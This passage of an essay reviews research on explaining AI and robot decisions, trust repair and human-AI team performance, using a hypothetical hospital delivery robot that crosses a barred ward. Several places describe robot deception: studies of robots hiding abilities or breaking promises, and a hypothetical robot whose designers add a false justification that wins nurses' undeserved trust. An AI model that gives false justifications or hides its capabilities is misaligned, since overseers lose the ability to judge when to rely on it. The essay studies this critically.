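Buijsman begins by accepting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did no better with a system that was right 86% of the time, mostly because they stuck to their own answers when it disagreed. Mistakes are also harder to correct without reasons, since someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has nothing to argue against.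 Buijsman also argues that autonomy and democratic legitimacy matter even when they don't improve outcomes. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases helps people challenge the system as a whole, but not an individual decision.

This isn't a ban on opaque AI. Buijsman concedes that current methods rarely provide proper explanations, and that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, nobody who cares only about outcomes can object to it. His solution is to give the system a different job:

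- A sepsis system suggests which tests to run, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results, which they can explain.
- An insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically, and an employee judges the rest without its help. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from a person.
- In a breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and either could refer the woman for further tests.

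The screening example fits his principle less well than the other examples do. A woman flagged only by the AI system can get an explanation of her eventual diagnosis, but not of why she was called back for more tests.

The hospital could adopt the same approach. The robot would report the broken lift and the likely delay, and someone at the ward desk would decide whether to let the robot in. That person would have up to four minutes to answer, because the short route takes six of the ten minutes available. The nurse could then ask a colleague for the reasons.

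### One crossing and a 1% error rate

Suppose instead that the hospital replaces the robot's planner with a trained network and lets the robot choose routes alone. Suppose also that a staff panel first reviews 10,000 simulated deliveries and judges 1% of the robot's choices wrong.

| Robot's choice | Panel judged it right | Panel judged it wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed a barred ward | 90 | 60 | 150 |
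| Stayed out | 9,810 | 40 | 9,850 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The robot then goes into service and crosses the nurse's ward once. She knows from the error rate that the hospital should expect some mistakes. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 deliveries would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if this crossing was a mistake, it would not discredit the test.

She would also be wrong to conclude that the crossing was 99% likely to be right. The robot crossed a barred ward in only 150 of the tests, and the panel judged 60 of those crossings (40%) wrong. A different network with the same 1% overall error rate could have made 3 wrong crossings out of 150 and wrongly stayed out 97 times, in which case only 2% of its crossings would have been wrong.

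The rate isn't a count of broken rules either. All 150 crossings broke the ban, but the panel marked 90 of them as right because it thought the blood mattered more. A nurse who gives more weight to infection would mark more of them wrong and get a higher error rate from the same test.

She also can't tell from any of these percentages what went wrong, if anything did. That matters because a network's errors depend on its inputs rather than on chance. If a broken lift and a badly printed label together led the robot onto her ward, they may do so again every day until someone repairs the lift.

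### Justifying a policy in advance

Defenders of the view can partly fix this with better statistics. The hospital could publish the error rate for crossings alone, and for each ward, so that the nurse could see whether her patients bore most of the risk. With 60 wrong crossings for every 90 right ones, the staff might well reject the network without needing to know how it works.

They can also say that a crossing should be justified before it happens. Theatre staff, infection specialists and ward nurses could agree that the robot may enter when the blood is urgent, the permitted route would be too slow and nobody is free to carry the box. They could also agree to withdraw it if wrong crossings exceeded some limit. Buijsman connects the reliability view with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. On Rawls's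 idea, a verdict is justified if the court applied that procedure consistently. Likewise, a crossing that met the agreed conditions would be justified even though nobody knew what the network had computed. The hospital could check its own records to see whether the conditions were met, and the nurse would have a proper answer.

If the conditions weren't met, the policy justifies keeping the robot but not what it did on her ward. Similarly, a fair trial system doesn't make it right to keep a particular innocent man in prison, which is why courts hear appeals. The comparison with medicines also weakens the defenders' case. Patients who suffer a known side effect have normally been told of the risk and agreed to take the drug, but the patients on the ward may never have heard of the robot. Agreement among staff is a weaker substitute for the patients' consent, although hospitals rely on such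 agreements for many other risks.

An advance policy also covers only the conflicts its writers foresaw. If the robot crosses the ward while smoke is filling the permitted corridor, and no rule covers smoke, the staff can still decide afterwards that entering was right. But before they add an exception for smoke and expect the robot to follow it, they need to know whether it was responding to the smoke.

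## What people ask and accept after a machine breaks a norm

Staff who have to write a rule about smoke have a practical reason to ask what the robot was responding to. Most people who see a machine misbehave don't have that reason, and they may want a different explanation or none. Researchers have tested this by having a machine do something unexpected or wrong, giving people different explanations, and measuring how blame and trust change.

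### Surprise and the demand for a reason

People often want to know why a machine surprised them even when it has done nothing wrong. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to explain moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud, and the network learned to produce similar sentences. One version used the squares around the frog and wrote short explanations, such as that cars to the left and in front had forced the frog to go right. The other used the whole board and wrote longer ones, such as that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

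Sixty-five people then compared the two styles. Asked which they would want from a companion robot whose action was "not wrong, but unexpected", 45 chose the longer explanations and 18 the shorter. The split was almost the same for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17), but people gave different reasons. After a mistake they wanted to find the faulty step and fix it, and after a surprise they wanted to understand how the robot saw the situation.

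People couldn't vote for having no explanation, or for one about the software or a rule, so the vote shows only that they preferred more detail. The evidence that they wanted a "why" comes from their written comments. The explanations also didn't have to be true to be popular. Human players had made the frog's moves, so the network was explaining decisions that no software had made. In an earlier experiment, 128 people still rated the network's sentences well above explanations picked at random from the players' recordings, including on how well the sentences showed why the agent behaved as it did. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations need not reveal the real decision process.

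How much explanation people want also depends on whether the surprise is welcome. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and colleagues in which 227 single adults in the United States used a fake dating site. The site told them it normally found five "top picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. People who got five trusted the site and felt little need to know how it worked. For those who got ten, a brief explanation was enough to raise trust, although the researchers had expected them to be content without one. Those who got two wanted a detailed explanation before they would trust the site. Sun suggests people who get an unexpected number may suspect that something is wrong with themselves.

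Neither the frog nor the dating site broke a moral norm. If the hospital robot crossed the nurse's ward every morning, she would soon stop being surprised, but she would have the same complaint because each crossing would still put her patients at risk. Information about how the system works may be enough to correct a surprised person's false expectation, but someone who objects to a broken norm may have already expected the violation.

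### Moral trust and performance trust

A machine that breaks a norm can lose people's confidence in its skill, its intentions, or both. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills for the task, benevolence means having priorities that match those of the person who relies on you, and integrity means keeping to principles that this person accepts. Other researchers distinguish performance trust (in competence and reliability) from moral trust (in good intentions and ethical conduct).

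*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) asks whether a moral failure and a performance failure of the same size reduce trust equally. It cites a classification by Clark in which integrity violations reduce trust more. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared the two in a laboratory and found that integrity violations did more damage to moral trust, while competence violations affected performance trust. A hospital that asked its staff only whether a robot was reliable might therefore miss most of the trust lost when the robot did something it was forbidden to do.

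### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

The most direct evidence about justification comes from Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They studied norm conflicts, in which some of the people around a robot will disapprove whatever it does. In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, they compared mere explanations, which cover only why the robot acted, with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the action upheld. On the nurse's ward, a mere explanation might be that the lift was out of order and the ward was the quicker route. A justification might add that a patient in surgery needed the blood, and that the robot put that need ahead of the ban.

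Justifications reduced moral disapproval of the robot's action and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when the participant directly disagreed with the robot's choice. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result that the same two researchers reported in 2023. In dilemmas where acting and not acting could both violate a norm, justifications preserved trust and reduced blame, whereas correct causal explanations did not.

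People can think a robot acted wrongly and still trust it more after hearing its justification. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the specific action while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The two judgments can differ because trust is about the robot's many future actions rather than the past one it is blamed for.

Suppose the nurse thinks that the robot was wrong to cross and would be wrong to cross again. She doesn't know whether it ignores bans and always takes the shortest route, or respects them unless urgent blood would be late. Over the next 100 deliveries for which her ward is the shortest route, a robot that ignores bans would cross 100 times, while one that makes an exception only for late, urgent blood might cross 5 times. If she thinks both are equally likely, she expects (100 + 5) ÷ 2 = 52.5 wrongful crossings. If a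 justification convinces her that the robot normally respects bans, she expects 5. She still condemns the crossing she saw, but she has a good reason to trust the robot more. She would have learned much less from hearing that the ward was the quicker way, because a robot that ignores bans could truthfully give the same explanation.

This account fits the finding about moral disagreement, since the nurse can disagree with the robot's ranking as long as she believes that the robot has one and that it rules out most of the norm violations she fears.

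Other results suggest that it isn't enough for a robot to mention a good motive. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) studied a social robot that behaved in morally ambiguous ways and said it was advancing its own interests, helping others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. When people saw the robot on video, the type of explanation had no significant effect on their judgments. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for one kind of behaviour if it appealed to what was normal, but they didn't trust it more. These results may differ from Phillips and Malle's because such general motives are compatible with almost any action, so even a robot that ignores bans could call its choice logical.

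People find some violations hard to justify. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of deception by robots. People offered the fewest justifications when a robot hid something about itself, such as an ability. In those cases they were also the most likely to implicate someone besides the robot in the deception. Most people can see why a robot might lie to spare someone's feelings, but it is much harder to name a norm that a robot would uphold by hiding that it was recording them.

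### When the listener was the one in danger

Phillips and Malle's participants judged the robot as observers, whereas Kox and colleagues put theirs in simulated danger. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, carried out two reconnaissance missions in a video-game-like landscape and were told to be as thorough and quick as possible. A partner who could detect explosives led the way. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot, though an experimenter controlled both.

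Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

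| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered significantly, with the last two returning almost to where they had started. After it explained its choice, only ability recovered, while integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. Students also found the partner that had chosen to take the risk less likeable, although they were not significantly less willing to take that partner on another mission.

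The pattern was the same for human and robot partners, which surprised the researchers. They cite an earlier study of a hypothetical runaway trolley, in which people blamed a human for diverting it towards a smaller group but a robot for failing to do so. They suspect their virtual soldier and robot were too similar for such differences to appear.

"We were losing time" is a weak justification, because the partner cited a goal of the mission without saying why speed should come before the student's safety. That may be why giving a reason made people think worse of the partner's intentions, in apparent conflict with Phillips and Malle's experiment. The students also bore the risk themselves, which may have made them less willing to accept the reason. In the hospital, a surgeon waiting for blood might accept the robot's ranking more readily than a patient on the ward would.

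The explanations in the experiment also differed in more than whether the cause was an error or a choice. Only the error explanation contained an admission of failure, and Kox and colleagues think this may have worked as an apology. Some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion.

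Students rated the partner's ability higher after it revealed that its sensor was too weak. This is troubling for anyone who wants calibrated reliance, because the partner still had the same sensor and the students were about to follow its next instruction. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting a mistake may have seemed a sign of self-reflection and an ability to learn. That would be a better reason for confidence if the partner could have done anything about the sensor. Students rated the partner's benevolence lower after the choice explanation, which looks reasonable because they had learned that it would risk their safety to save time. The researchers accept that losing trust can be a sensible response.

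### Apologies, denials and compensation

Research on trust repair has mostly studied responses simpler than justification, such as apologies, denials and promises. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe the results as mixed and suggest that people's beliefs about robot minds may be one reason. Some repairs may work better on people who think robots can feel, and others on people who think robots can have intentions. In a separate experiment with 240 participants, they found that no verbal repair fully restored trust once a robot had made three mistakes. This is partly reassuring, since people should give less weight to what a robot says as its record gets worse.

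An attempt to repair trust can also succeed for bad reasons. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes research on reactions to a tax accountant accused of deliberately filing taxes improperly. People trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than after an apology. Sebo and colleagues then compared apologies and denials in a live competitive game, in which a robot broke a promise not to use one of the game's special powers against the player.

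Later findings conflict. According to Kox and colleagues, some studies found that denials work better after integrity violations and apologies work better after failures of ability, while others found the opposite. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's experiment, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whichever kind of trust the robot had violated. Even if denials reliably restored trust, a hospital could hardly let its robot falsely deny entering a ward.

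*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral violations and performance failures. Compensation was the most effective, which counts against the idea that people mainly want a better account of what happened. The patients on the nurse's ward were put at risk for the benefit of someone in the operating theatre, and they would still be at risk even if they fully accepted the justification. Disinfecting the ward afterwards would reduce that risk. But the hospital might disinfect the ward after every crossing and never ask whether the crossings were necessary.

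### Explanations that nobody believes

People also consider whether an explanation makes sense coming from a machine. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) analysed the responses of 292 Americans to a picture of either a person or a small humanoid robot offering a cookie. In some versions, the offer included two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of this explanation at an average of 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot.

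The less plausible people found the explanation, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever was offering the cookie, and the less likely they were to accept it. The researchers expected implausibility to reduce moral trust more than performance trust, because the suspicion is about hidden motives, but they found no such difference.

However, Lebrun and colleagues measured how plausible people found the robot's explanation but didn't vary its plausibility, and they asked about it after people had decided whether to eat the cookie. People who distrusted the robot from the start may have found its explanation implausible for that reason. The researchers didn't measure trust before the offer, so they can't say how much the explanation changed it. An overgenerous offer is also, at most, a mild norm violation.

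If implausible explanations do cause suspicion, designers have a practical reason not to have robots claim human motives. The nurse might distrust a robot that said it was worried about the patient in surgery, but believe one that reported an urgent label on the box. A plausible explanation can still be false, though. She would find the report about the label just as plausible if the box held routine blood.

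### Reasons for refusing an order

When someone orders a robot to break a norm, its response can also reveal which norms it recognises. Hanson and colleagues studied orders that were both wrong and difficult, giving a robot two good reasons to refuse. Ninety-seven Americans watched videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants had read that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine orders and chose the best of four refusals for each.

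| Refusal | Times chosen |
| --- | --- |
| No reason ("I cannot do that") | 20 |
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| Total | 291 |

Of the 291 choices, 258 (89%) included the moral reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action made a difference. Hanson and colleagues point out that a robot that mentions only its physical limits may imply that it would obey if it could. Some participants who chose the moral reason alone considered the physical one irrelevant. Those who chose both often wanted a clearer idea of what the robot could do, or thought the answer would discourage people from asking again.

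The choices are good evidence that people don't want a robot to leave out the norm, but they don't justify leaving out the mechanism. Even though participants already knew what the robot could do, 48% of their choices included that information. Participants also considered the order fairly wrong even when the cup was empty, rating it 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the result may not hold for a rule whose importance people dispute.

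Hanson and colleagues asked which refusal people preferred, but a particular robot may not be able to give that refusal truthfully. For example, a robot with no rule against throwing coffee could give the popular moral refusal when its arm is simply too weak to throw. People would then believe that it was safe around sleeping colleagues, which would stop being true if somebody fitted a stronger arm.

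### Separating deserved from undeserved trust

Many of these experiments describe or show people an event and then ask about their attitudes, as the shopping robot evaluation did. Kox's students had a task, but they were told to follow their partner, so they couldn't show distrust by taking another path. Attitudes are an imperfect guide to what people would do. *When Robots Say No* discusses evidence that people decide whether to delegate a task to a robot partly by judging its ability and intentions, not by overall trust alone. Live games come closer to measuring real reliance, but players can also rely on a robot that doesn't deserve it.

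The nurse's calculation shows how a justification can win undeserved trust. After hearing the justification, she expected 5 crossings in 100 deliveries. If the robot ignores bans, and its designers added the justification because it calms people, there will be 100. She would answer a trust questionnaire the same way whether or not the justification was true. An experiment that measures only perceived trustworthiness can therefore show that justifications increase it, but not that the increase is desirable.

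A better experiment would use two robots that behave identically at first and differently later. Both would first carry urgent blood across a ward they were banned from entering. One would obey bans unless doing so would make urgent blood late, while the other would always take the shortest route. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the robots, then give them a justification for the crossing, a mere explanation of it, or no account. The wording would be the same for both robots, so the justification would be true of only one. Each participant would then supervise a series of deliveries, accepting or overruling the robot's choice of route, and would earn money for correct decisions. The researchers would say in advance which deliveries justified a crossing, so that the robot's priorities would not be in dispute.

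Suppose the robot that respects bans makes a good choice in 90% of these deliveries, and the one that ignores them does so in 20%. Suppose also that participants cannot tell good choices from bad, and accept half of them when they hear no account and 80% after the justification. A participant's decision is correct if they accept a good choice or overrule a bad one.

| Robot | Correct decisions with no account | Correct decisions after the justification |
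| --- | --- | --- |
| Respects bans | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% |
| Ignores bans | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50% | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% |

The justification increases acceptance equally for both robots, and a questionnaire might show the same gain in trust for each. But it improves people's decisions about the robot that respects bans and makes their decisions about the other robot worse than guessing. If the two robots were equally common, people would decide correctly 53% of the time on average, barely more often than with no account.

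Real participants would probably notice if a robot kept taking routine cargo through barred wards, and would start to overrule it. The experiment could measure how long this takes, and whether people who heard a false justification take longer than people who heard nothing. The researchers could also let half the participants check the justification before the deliveries begin, by asking each robot what it would have done with routine cargo and seeing the route its planner computes. If those participants overruled the ban-ignoring robot from the first delivery while the others kept accepting its choices, the hospital would have a strong reason to give its nurses the same check.

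## Does knowing how a system works help people work with it?

Researchers could find out whether an explanation helps people rely on a robot at the right times by paying them for good decisions about when to overrule it. Most studies measure something easier. Some test understanding, such as by asking people what caused a failure or what the system will do next. Many ask people how much they trust the system. Others test calibrated reliance by recording when people follow the system and when they overrule it. Another outcome is joint performance, which is how well the person and the system do together. A person can get better results with a system than without it and still do worse than the system would alone. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and harm another.

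### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify decisions into eight patterns by whether the person's own judgment, the system's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. In "detrimental over-reliance", for example, the person was right but followed the system's wrong advice.

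Suppose a nurse at the ward desk has to approve the hospital robot's route for 100 deliveries. Each time, she decides what she would do, sees the robot's choice and then gives a final answer. She and the robot are both right in 55 cases and both wrong in 5. In 25 cases only the robot is right, and in 15 only she is. The robot alone would therefore get 80 right, and she alone would get 70. When they agree, she keeps the shared answer. The hospital then adds a fluent account of the planner's workings to every recommendation, with these (invented) results:

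| Outcome | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding: quiz questions about the planner she gets right | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Reliance: follows the robot when only it is right | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Reliance: follows the robot when only she is right | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Joint performance: final decisions right | 55 + 15 + 12 = 82 | 55 + 20 + 3 = 78 |

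After the explanation, she knows more about the robot and trusts it more, but her decisions are worse. Before, when they disagreed, she followed the robot 60% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Now she follows it 80% of the time in both cases, so her choice no longer depends on whether it is right. Researchers who looked only at the quiz and the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanation worked.

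Campagner and colleagues' patterns also show what it takes for a team to beat its machine:

team's right decisions − machine's right decisions = machine's errors the person corrects − machine's right answers the person spoils

Without the explanation, the nurse corrects 12 of the robot's errors but changes 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 2 more answers right than the robot alone. With the explanation, she corrects 3 errors and changes 5 right answers, so the team gets 2 fewer right. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people can become less willing to correct an algorithm that has a large advantage over them. Researchers can detect this only if they record what people think before the advice appears.

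### "How" and "why" messages behind the wheel

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early comparison in which 64 students drove a simulated 12-kilometre course. The car braked by itself when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared in the road. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the drivers heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", the "why" message. A third group heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

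Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suspect that the "how" message encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car, although it could only brake and they still had to steer. Drivers accepted the system more when it mentioned the obstacle. The combined message went with the safest driving but also produced the most negative feelings, perhaps because drivers had to take in two things at once. Asking customers only how they felt would therefore have led a carmaker to drop it.

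The results are more limited than the abstract's claim that "why" messages improve driving. The message "Obstacle ahead" helped only when the car also announced that it was braking. On its own, it made no difference compared with no message. The researchers found an effect on only one of six measures of driving, which included collisions and speeding, with 16 drivers in each group.

Neither message described how the car worked. "Car is braking" announced an action, and "Obstacle ahead" gave the fact the car was responding to, which Malle would class as a belief if the car can have beliefs. The experiment is therefore some evidence against announcing an action without its context, but it provides little evidence about operational transparency. Testing that might have meant telling drivers what the sensors could detect, or reminding them that the system never steers.

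Lim, Dey and Avrahami used the same words differently in an experiment published in 2009. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's inputs and outputs, with various explanations, and then took a test on how it worked. The "why" explanations listed the input conditions that had produced an output, so they were a form of operational transparency about a single decision. People who received them understood the system better and trusted it more. Explanations helped less when they covered why the system had not given a different output, how to get a particular output, or what it would do with other inputs. "Why" explanations helped most in both experiments, but in one they described the obstacle in the road and in the other the rule that the software had applied.

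In a more recent successor to Koo's study, *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) tested whether a self-driving car could teach people to drive. They put 41 people who had never raced into a simulator of a Californian racetrack. The participants drove, watched an AI coach drive four laps, and drove again. Some heard only where the car was going, such as "to the left edge of the track". Others also learned why, for example because that line reduces the grip needed to get round the curve. One group saw the best line projected onto the track instead of hearing it described, and a control group got no explanation.

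The content of the coach's explanations and their presentation both affected how well people drove afterwards. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the differences to where the information directed people's attention, how much it reduced their uncertainty and whether it overloaded them. They recommend efficient explanations in a form that suits the content. With about ten people in each group, the study provides little evidence about which combination is best. It also measured how well people learned a skill, not whether they knew when to rely on a car.

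### What transparent displays do for operators

Operators who supervise machines usually have more time than drivers, and their displays can show more information. In 2022, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. When people supervised automated agents or responded to the agents' proposals, transparency tended to improve their awareness of the situation and their performance without adding to their mental workload. The effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display.

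This supports showing operators more information, but it can't show whether they need to know how an agent works or why it acted. Displays based on Chen's three levels of transparency, for example, present the agent's state, reasoning and forecasts together. If an operator does better with all three, any of them could be the cause.

Extra information can also hinder experts. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes two experiments in which people worked alongside an AI teammate. The benefits of explanation depended heavily on who was in the team. Experts performed worse when they received a simplified account of the AI's policy, apparently because reading it took more attention than it was worth.

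Telling people about goals and beliefs doesn't guarantee better teamwork either. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. Measuring only perceptions therefore can't show whether reason explanations help people work with a system, and neither can measuring only quiz scores on how the system works.

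### What the meta-analyses find

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20² = 0.04). Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result shows little about whether people relied on the systems at the right times.

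*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results on performance from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that made predictions or classifications. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed those studies to see whether it mattered that participants found out the right answers as they went along. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, which produces text or images, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers.

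All three use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A g of 0.53 means the average person working with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Analysis | Comparison | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| 2024 | Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
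| Re-analysis | The same, with explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Re-analysis | The same, with explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| 2026 | Team against human alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 2026 | Team against the better of human and AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On average in the 2024 analysis, people did better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams did worse than the better member alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. Team performance depended on which member was better at the task. Teams outperformed both members when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

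Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice. If so, an explanation that the nurse cannot check against what she knows may persuade her without helping her judge the advice.

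The re-analysis suggests that explanations might be more useful when people also learn the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. Teams that got explanations without it did clearly worse than their better member, while teams that got both tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. For example, the nurse might notice over several weeks that the robot tends to be wrong when its explanation cites the lift sensor. She could not learn this from the explanations alone, and if she knew only which decisions had turned out badly, she might not connect them with the sensor.

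This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Many collaborators would also find useful feedback hard to get. For example, a nurse who sends the robot by the longer route may never learn whether the delay harmed the patient.

In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This comparison is less demanding than the one behind the 2024 result, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Anyone who is worse at a task than the AI can improve just by copying it. If an explanation persuaded the nurse to always obey the robot instead of ignoring it, her score would rise from 70 to 80, even though she had learned nothing about when it was wrong. Explanations from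 generative AI may also contain facts or worked steps that help with the task.

The researchers call the finding exploratory. Studies with explanations may differ from the rest in many other ways, and the analysis did not correct for the number of features it tested. AI agents also searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of that work. These limitations cast little doubt on the broader result, which resembles the 2024 one even though it draws on almost entirely different studies.

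### Explanations that people leave unopened

Experiments that show everyone an explanation may overstate its usefulness, because people at work can ignore it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes research by the economist Alex Chan in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them. People who earned more if the loan was repaid were particularly likely to skip the explanation when they knew it might involve race or gender. This difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender.

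Chan also found that people can fail to see when an explanation would be useful. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have been worth more, since anyone who knew that the label was based on the gap could now discount the label. The amount rose only after the researchers explained this reasoning to them, and the increase was 23.7%.

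The example shows that operational transparency can help a collaborator in a way that a good track record can't. The participants had information the AI lacked, and they needed to find out whether it affected the result. A nurse who has just seen the lift working is in the same position. If she knows that the robot chose her ward because its data showed the lift as broken, she can correct the error.

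### Faith in numbers

An explanation can also impress people who cannot use it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine themselves stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. Three robots made the same moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One justified its actions, for example by saying that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only described its actions ("I will stand still"). The third displayed a column of five numbers, most to eight decimal places.

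The numbers were Q-values, a learning system's estimates of how good each action is. The justifications came from a separate language system trained to produce plausible reasons. The robots chose the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers were closer to the actual computation than either of the other accounts. But nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to, so they could learn almost nothing from the numbers.

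The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no AI training. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how confident they felt in each, and how willing they would be to give it another chance. On all five measures, the students preferred the robot that gave justifications. Friendliness was the only measure on which the people without training preferred it to the robot that described its actions, so plain descriptions suited them nearly as well.

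Neither group found the numbers easy to understand, yet the students ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent than the one that described its actions. People without training showed no clear preference on intelligence, though they ranked the numerical robot last on everything else. From the participants' written comments, Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the students were more prone to it. Technical training seems to have made some of the students more willing to assume that the numbers meant something.

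This is a good argument against presenting raw values as transparency, but a weaker one against operational transparency in general, because labels would have let people use the same numbers to understand the robot's options. The study also measured only impressions. Participants watched videos and never had to decide whether to stop a robot, so the results can't show how much harm their faith in numbers would have done.

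### Finding a fault

When a machine fails by accident, the person helping it usually needs to know what went wrong with the mechanism or its surroundings. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, give the example of a factory robot that can't pick up a screw. A worker should move the container if the screws are out of reach, but that won't help if something is blocking the camera.

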